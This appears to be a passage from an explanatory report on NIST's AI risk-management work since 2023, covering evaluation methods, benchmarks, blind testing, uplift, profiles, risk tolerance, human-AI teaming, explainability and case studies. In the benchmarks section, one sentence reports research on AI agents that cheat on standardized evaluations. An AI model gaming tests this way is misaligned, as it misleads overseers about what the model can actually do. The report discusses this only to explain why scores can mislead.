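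| Define and construct | Chooses two Blocks: correct answers, and correct action by residents. Plans two Events: a scripted test with 200 addresses, and a two-week trial with 40 households. Chooses two Tools: a program that compares answers with the official schedule, and a form on which collection crews note mistakes. |
| Apply and measure | Runs both Events. The chatbot answers correctly for 194 of 200 addresses (97 percent). In the trial, 9 of 40 households (22.5 percent) put out the wrong bin at least once. |
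| Synthesize and interrogate | Looks for the reason the results differ. The trial included a holiday, which moved every pickup by a day, while the script covered only ordinary weeks. The town adds holidays to the chatbot's data and repeats both Events. |

The 97 percent figure is accurate, but it measures something narrower than what the town cared about. If the town had started from a convenient test instead of its objective, it would have stopped at that figure. The last stage also matters, because the two figures alone don't show that holidays were the problem.

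NIST also warns in the draft about Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it their target. If the town paid its supplier by the score on the 200 addresses, the supplier could perfect those answers and ignore holidays. According to Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation and stresses testing in real conditions, much as it did with the three levels of ARIA. Marks likes that there is no standard list of tests. In his experience, organizations get good at proving they completed an assessment without proving they assessed the right risk, and he expects some to turn this framework into a checklist as well.

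But that flexibility makes results hard to compare. If two suppliers each designed a TEVV-Athlon for their own chatbot, the Blocks and Events would differ, so the town could not use the results to choose between them. TechNet had asked for standard metrics partly for this reason. The draft also sets no pass mark, so whether 9 households in 40 is acceptable again depends on risk tolerance.

NIST's first question to commenters was how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, the terms that make up the name of the method in priority 2. The Roadmap had used these terms since January 2023, but their definitions were still open to revision in late 2026.

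### Benchmarks, blind tests and uplift

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks, and software scores the answers, so the results are easier to compare than those of a custom assessment but may be less relevant to any particular use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, guidance on benchmarks from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the US AI Safety Institute was renamed in 2025. NIST released the guidance as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the objective, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST writes that benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective but are useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money.

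CAISI had published research on AI agents that cheat on standardized evaluations, which is evidence that benchmark scores can mislead. In the March slides, NIST also listed two related documents without calling them drafts. AI 800-3 covers statistical models for evaluations, and AI 800-4 covers monitoring after deployment. AI 800-4 does address one of the subjects TechNet raised, though outside the zero draft.

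In July 2026 NIST launched a testing service called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), as *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on July 27. Many benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen the questions during training, and a high score may reflect memory more than skill. AITE addresses this by having a data provider give NIST a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit their models, and NIST runs the tests. The data provider learns how well leading models do its task, and the model providers learn how their models compare on the same data.

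AITE is a working program, so it doesn't go through the stages of a NIST document, but NIST is building it in phases. According to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026), the first phase focuses on models that analyze images together with text in three domains, including quantum science. Testing models on unseen data makes their scores more trustworthy as measures of skill. The scores don't show what happens when people use the models, which ARIA and the TEVV-Athlon try to cover.

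Under an executive order of September 29, 2026, NIST is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) for the same systems, so titles from the last months of 2026 use the new term. CAISI also became CAISSI as a result. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, gives the full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

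The latest addition to the testing work was the new center's draft on uplift, which is the improvement in what people can do when they have an AI system. If 10 of 50 people complete a task using a search engine, and 18 of another 50 complete it using both a search engine and an AI system, the uplift is 16 percentage points. Uplift is close to the marginal risk that the Frontier Model Forum wanted NIST to cover, if the task is harmful and the comparison group has realistic alternatives. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the document, SP 2400-801, as an initial public draft on November 24, 2026. Comments are open until February 22, 2027.

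### Profiles for infrastructure and cybersecurity

Work on priority 3 was at an earlier stage than most of the testing drafts. On April 7, 2026, in slides for a webinar on AI agents, NIST (2026) announced a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. This is a sensible subject for a profile because a failure there could endanger people who never chose to use AI. But the concept note doesn't yet include actions that an electricity company could take.

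In February 2026 the Treasury released a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework with 230 control objectives. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the framework as aligned with NIST's work. Like the State Department's human rights profile, it came from outside NIST, as the Roadmap had envisaged.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) adapts version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, not the AI RMF, so it is not a product of priority 3. It covers three tasks: securing an organization's AI systems, using AI to defend the organization, and resisting attackers who use AI. The first task supports the AI RMF's characteristic of security and resilience, but a company following the profile would not work through Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

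NIST released it as a preliminary draft, which comes before the initial public draft, on December 16, 2025, and took comments until January 30, 2026, according to the National Law Review. A May 2026 plan (NIST, 2026) placed working sessions that spring between the two drafts, followed by another public workshop and the final version. More than 6,500 people had joined the community that helped NIST prepare the text, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, but some security professionals found that it lacked guidance for systems in which one AI directs the work of others.

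## 2023 to 2026: the seven priorities on guidance, evidence and education

Most of NIST's recent drafts concern standards, testing and profiles. Priorities 4 to 10 deal more with how the people around an AI system weigh competing goals, how much risk they accept, how they supervise and explain the software, and what they learn from using the framework. NIST has published useful work on several of these subjects since January 2023, but much of it comes from its human-factors research or its cybersecurity guidance, and little of it directly answers the Roadmap's questions.

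### Trade-offs

An example shows why guidance on trade-offs (priority 4) is hard to write. An imaginary health service uses software to divide its nurses among districts by the number of people with diabetes in each. To protect patients' privacy, the service adds a random number to every count before the software receives it. Differential privacy, a standard mathematical form of this technique, has a setting called epsilon (ε). Adding or removing one patient can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. With the most common way of generating the random number for a simple count, the average error is 1/ε patients.

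| ε | Maximum effect of one patient on the probability of a result | Average error | Error in a district with 1,000 patients | Error in a district with 20 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 2.72 | 1 patient | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.1 | Factor of 1.11 | 10 patients | 1% | 50% |

The setting in the second row protects everyone's privacy better than the first but makes every count ten times less accurate. This has little effect on the large district, but the small one could easily get half the nurses it needs, so the stronger setting is also less fair. Which row is better depends on how much accuracy the health service will give up for privacy, and in which districts.

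Guidance could still help by asking teams to look for redesigns before they accept a trade-off. For example, the service might combine ten small districts into one area with 200 patients, which would reduce the average error at the stronger setting from 50 to 5 percent. It would then have to divide the nurses within that area some other way, but that may be an easier problem.

By July 2026, NIST had not changed the Roadmap's entry on trade-offs. This is only weak evidence that the work remains undone, because NIST has barely edited the page since 2023.

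NIST's research report *AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024) touches on the problem. It considers how to score a system that does several things at once, such as making predictions and recommending actions. It calls combining the separate measures into one score "non-trivial" and leaves that to future research. Trade-offs among trustworthiness characteristics raise a similar difficulty, because any combined score needs weights, and choosing them means deciding which characteristics matter most.

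### Risk tolerance

For priority 9, the most useful material comes from NIST's cybersecurity work. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, SP 800-221 (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2023), explains how to manage technology risks together with an organization's financial and other risks. NIST published the final version in November 2023.

Quinn and colleagues define risk appetite as the broad amount and type of risk that senior leaders will accept in pursuit of their goals, and risk tolerance as a more specific limit within that appetite. In one example, leaders want email to work for the large majority of the day, and the matching tolerance is that no interruption may last more than five minutes during core hours.

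The hospital with the patient-sorting software could use the same two steps. Its board might declare a low appetite for delays in urgent care. The emergency department would turn this into a tolerance of 2 missed urgent cases per 1,000 and check the software's record every month. A rate of 3 per 1,000 would exceed the limit and require a response. The hospital would know who sets the limit, who applies it and what happens when the software exceeds it, but not why the limit should be 2 instead of 1.

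The examples in SP 800-221 have the same weakness. Besides the email example, the document gives five pairs of appetite and tolerance statements. None is about AI, and only one includes a reason for its number. In that example, a university accepts that up to 10 percent of student laptops will be lost or stolen, because preventing this would probably cost more than the laptops. The university also has to ban sensitive data from the devices. This reasoning is sensible for laptops because the university bears both costs, but it works badly for missed emergencies, where the hospital saves the money and the patients suffer the harm.

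NIST's more recent *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) describes the process in greater detail. It is a final report on including cybersecurity in enterprise risk management (ERM), the management of all of an organization's risks together. An organization derives its tolerance statements from its priorities, its stakeholders' values, its budget and its appetite statements. The stakeholders' values are one way to bring patients into the decision, but the inputs don't include a comparison with current practice, such as how many urgent cases an experienced nurse misses. For AI risks, NIST refers readers to SP 800-221.

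On October 22, 2026, NIST issued an initial public draft of SP 800-221 Revision 1. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists super intelligence among the risks it covers and gives December 7 as the deadline for comments. The draft's keywords include risk appetite and risk tolerance (Witte, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, 2026).

According to NIST, the revision includes updated material on risk culture and risk capacity and recognizes several ways to quantify risk. Risk capacity usually means the most risk an organization could bear, which limits its risk appetite. A hospital's capacity might be the losses it could survive financially, but that limit may still be far too high for its patients.

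The draft should help organizations that already manage enterprise risk add AI to their existing process. It is less suited to choosing a risk tolerance. NIST wants organizations to express risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them. Expressing risks this way could largely leave out harm to people who never complain, whereas the AI RMF directly covers harm to individuals and communities. None of the changes NIST announced provides a method for setting a risk tolerance for an AI system.

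### Human-AI teaming

Theofanos and colleagues' taxonomy (NIST AI 200-1), published in March 2024, is NIST's main publication since the Roadmap on how people and AI systems divide work. It lists 16 activities that an AI system can contribute to a person's task, including detection, monitoring, prediction, recommendation and decision making. The categories don't depend on the technology or the industry. A system that watches for wildfires and one that watches a factory machine both do monitoring, so lessons about testing one might apply to the other. Theofanos and colleagues derived the list from common industrial uses and checked it against collections of AI projects at NIST and across the federal government. They left further validation to later research.

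The taxonomy classifies what the system contributes, and deliberately leaves out how the person and the system interact. That makes it a poor tool for configuring a team, as the hospital can again illustrate:

- A nurse sees the software's rating and then decides how urgent the case is.
- A nurse makes a decision first, then sees the rating and may reconsider.
- The software decides, and a nurse reviews a sample of its decisions later.

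The last arrangement counts as decision making by the system. The other two count as recommendation, but they could produce quite different results. A nurse who sees the rating first may just agree with it, while a nurse who decides first will notice any disagreement. Guidance under priority 7 would need evidence on which arrangement helps nurses catch more of the software's mistakes, and how much time each takes.

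NIST has since studied people's trust in AI. Its *Human-Centered AI* page, updated on October 28, 2026, describes an online study of federal employees and members of the public, published in 2025. Participants imagined using AI in various settings and rated their trust on scales developed for older kinds of automation. The results mostly agreed with existing theories of trust, and NIST used them to write questions for ARIA's field testing.

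A valid trust scale would be useful for studying teams, but trust alone doesn't measure good oversight, because a nurse may trust a faulty system or distrust a reliable one. Researchers would have to compare people's trust with the system's actual performance and see whether people overrule it when it is wrong. They can't do this if participants only imagine using the system.

NIST also interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts in 2022, and published the results in 2024. Ideas about ethics and what makes humans distinct were central to how both groups saw AI. A newer project on why and how employees use generative AI is just beginning. NIST presents none of this work as guidance on configuring teams or supervising systems.

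Appendix A of the framework already described the work of the human factors specialists who would use such guidance. Their work includes involving users in design and adapting a system to users' experience. Priority 7 was to help specialists carry out these responsibilities.

### Explainability and interpretability

For priority 8, NIST had a head start from two reports published in 2021. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues set out what an explainable system should do:

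- **Explanation:** it provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which it was designed, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

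The second and third principles can conflict. A full account of a large model's calculations would be accurate but useless to almost everybody. A chatbot can have the opposite problem, giving a clear and convincing reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8367), Broniatowski distinguished explanation from interpretation much as NIST later did in AI RMF 1.0. An explanation describes the mechanism behind an output, and an interpretation relates the output to the user's goals and knowledge. Suppose software flags a water pump for repair. The explanation might be that vibration at a certain frequency exceeded a threshold, which would help an engineer check the software. The interpretation might be that a bearing is wearing out and the crew should replace it at the next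 shutdown. The plant manager needs the interpretation more, and could make a good decision without knowing the frequency.

NIST referred readers of AI RMF 1.0 to both reports. One action in its 2024 Generative AI Profile lists techniques for MEASURE 2.9, the outcome on explaining models and interpreting their output. For example, an organization can change a prompt slightly to see how the answer changes.

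The organization has less help in deciding how much explanation a given risk requires. If the pump supplies an ornamental fountain, the crew can act on an unexplained warning and accept the occasional wasted trip. If it supplies a dialysis ward, engineers may need to know whether the warning reflects wear or a faulty sensor before they shut anything down. Connecting explainability to risk management would mean relating the strength and accuracy of an explanation to consequences like these. The 2021 reports provide the vocabulary for this and the profile provides some techniques, but the organization still has to make the connection itself.

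### Measuring the framework's effectiveness

A program evaluation under priority 5 would have to answer three increasingly difficult questions: how many organizations use the framework, whether they then change their practices, such as by testing systems they used to buy untested, and whether those changes reduce harm. A survey could answer the first, although companies may claim to use a voluntary framework after reading little more than its summary. Auditors could examine the second by comparing records from before and after adoption.

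The question about harm is much harder, partly because good risk management changes what an organization notices. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that organizations find ways to detect and track errors, incidents and negative impacts. For example, a company's AI systems might make 100 harmful errors a year, of which it detects and records 20. If the company adopts the framework, cuts the total to 60 and detects half of them, it will record 30. Recorded errors will have risen by 50 percent even though the actual number of harmful errors fell by 40 percent.

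Comparing adopters with other companies doesn't solve the problem, since careful companies are probably more likely to adopt a voluntary framework. A better study would follow similar organizations that adopt it at different times and have outsiders check all of them for errors in the same way.

NIST began collecting experience with the framework six months after its release. In July 2023 it held a workshop with the Block Center at Carnegie Mellon University on putting the framework into practice. Experts discussed possible uses in financial services, labor, healthcare, local government and nonprofit organizations. At that stage they could identify obstacles and promising uses but could hardly measure effects.

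Work on incidents may eventually provide better data on harm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced IR 8621, the final report on a workshop that more than 400 people attended in May 2026. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Participants suggested future work that included sharing information about incidents, collecting evidence, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Shared records would let an evaluator compare organizations if the organizations agreed on what counts as an incident. The report is about handling incidents, and NIST does not present it as an evaluation of the AI RMF.

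The delay is a problem now that NIST is revising the framework. Without a proper evaluation, NIST would have to rely on comments and individual accounts to judge which parts of the text have helped.

### Case studies

NIST has made more visible progress on priority 6, because its AI Resource Center hosts accounts from organizations that have used the framework. One of the most informative comes from the City of San José in California, which compared its existing AI governance with the framework in 2023. The city already had centralized oversight, risk assessments and a public register of algorithms, according to the Digital Government Hub's summary of City of San José (2023). It also scored itself by category of governance, giving it a baseline for measuring later changes.

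The comparison exposed gaps, and the city recommended adding a formal citywide AI policy, education for staff, ways for users to give feedback, and thorough evaluation of systems in the field. The last recommendation is useful for other governments because a city can assess a system's risks before buying it and list it in a public register, yet still not know how well it works in use.

San José's report covers part of what the Roadmap calls for in a case study. It describes the city's experience and the problems it found, and it ties the remedies to a strategic plan for 2023 and 2024. It focuses on gaps and next steps, with less on money or staff time. The city wrote the report before carrying out its recommendations, so it doesn't include their results. A follow-up with new scores would make it far more valuable, especially if somebody outside the city government did the scoring. Evidence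 on whether the feedback channel uncovered errors that staff had missed would be even more informative.

The same site has a success story about Workday, which sells human resources and finance software. According to NIST, Workday's responsible AI team was developing templates and operating procedures from the framework. Workday also joined the Future of Privacy Forum in establishing best practices for workplace AI, which cover tools for consequential employment decisions such as hiring.

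These are signs of a change in practice, and another company could learn from them how to turn a general outcome into a form that staff fill in. They don't show that job applicants were treated more fairly. The format also favors organizations that are pleased with their work, although the Roadmap specifically included the challenges of using the framework, and NIST might learn more from a company that tried the framework and gave up.

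NIST also collects another kind of "use case", which is easy to confuse with these accounts. In its research on evaluation scenarios, experts fill in a worksheet describing a possible use of AI, including its users, intended outcomes, likely impacts and measures of success. Researchers then use language models and human reviewers to expand the worksheets into more detailed scenarios for testing. NIST has worked on this method for financial services and manufacturing. The scenarios can help an organization plan a test, but they don't describe anyone's experience of using the AI RMF.

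### Tutorials and other resources

The Playbook is NIST's most substantial teaching resource for priority 10. For each outcome, NIST gives background, suggested actions, questions for documentation and further reading. The first entry under Measure has twelve suggested actions, from choosing metrics to comparing a system's performance before and after release. The reading lists range from statistics textbooks to research on archives and discrimination, which fits the Roadmap's call for material that crosses disciplines. NIST also runs webinars and has published a short explainer video, and the AI Resource Center brings much of the material together. There is still little teaching material for particular audiences, and a nurse and a software engineer who look up the same outcome in the Playbook find the same text. In the Roadmap, NIST had wanted outside experts to write such material with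 its help. In late October 2026, NIST was reviewing the Resource Center's website for compliance with the order on super intelligence.
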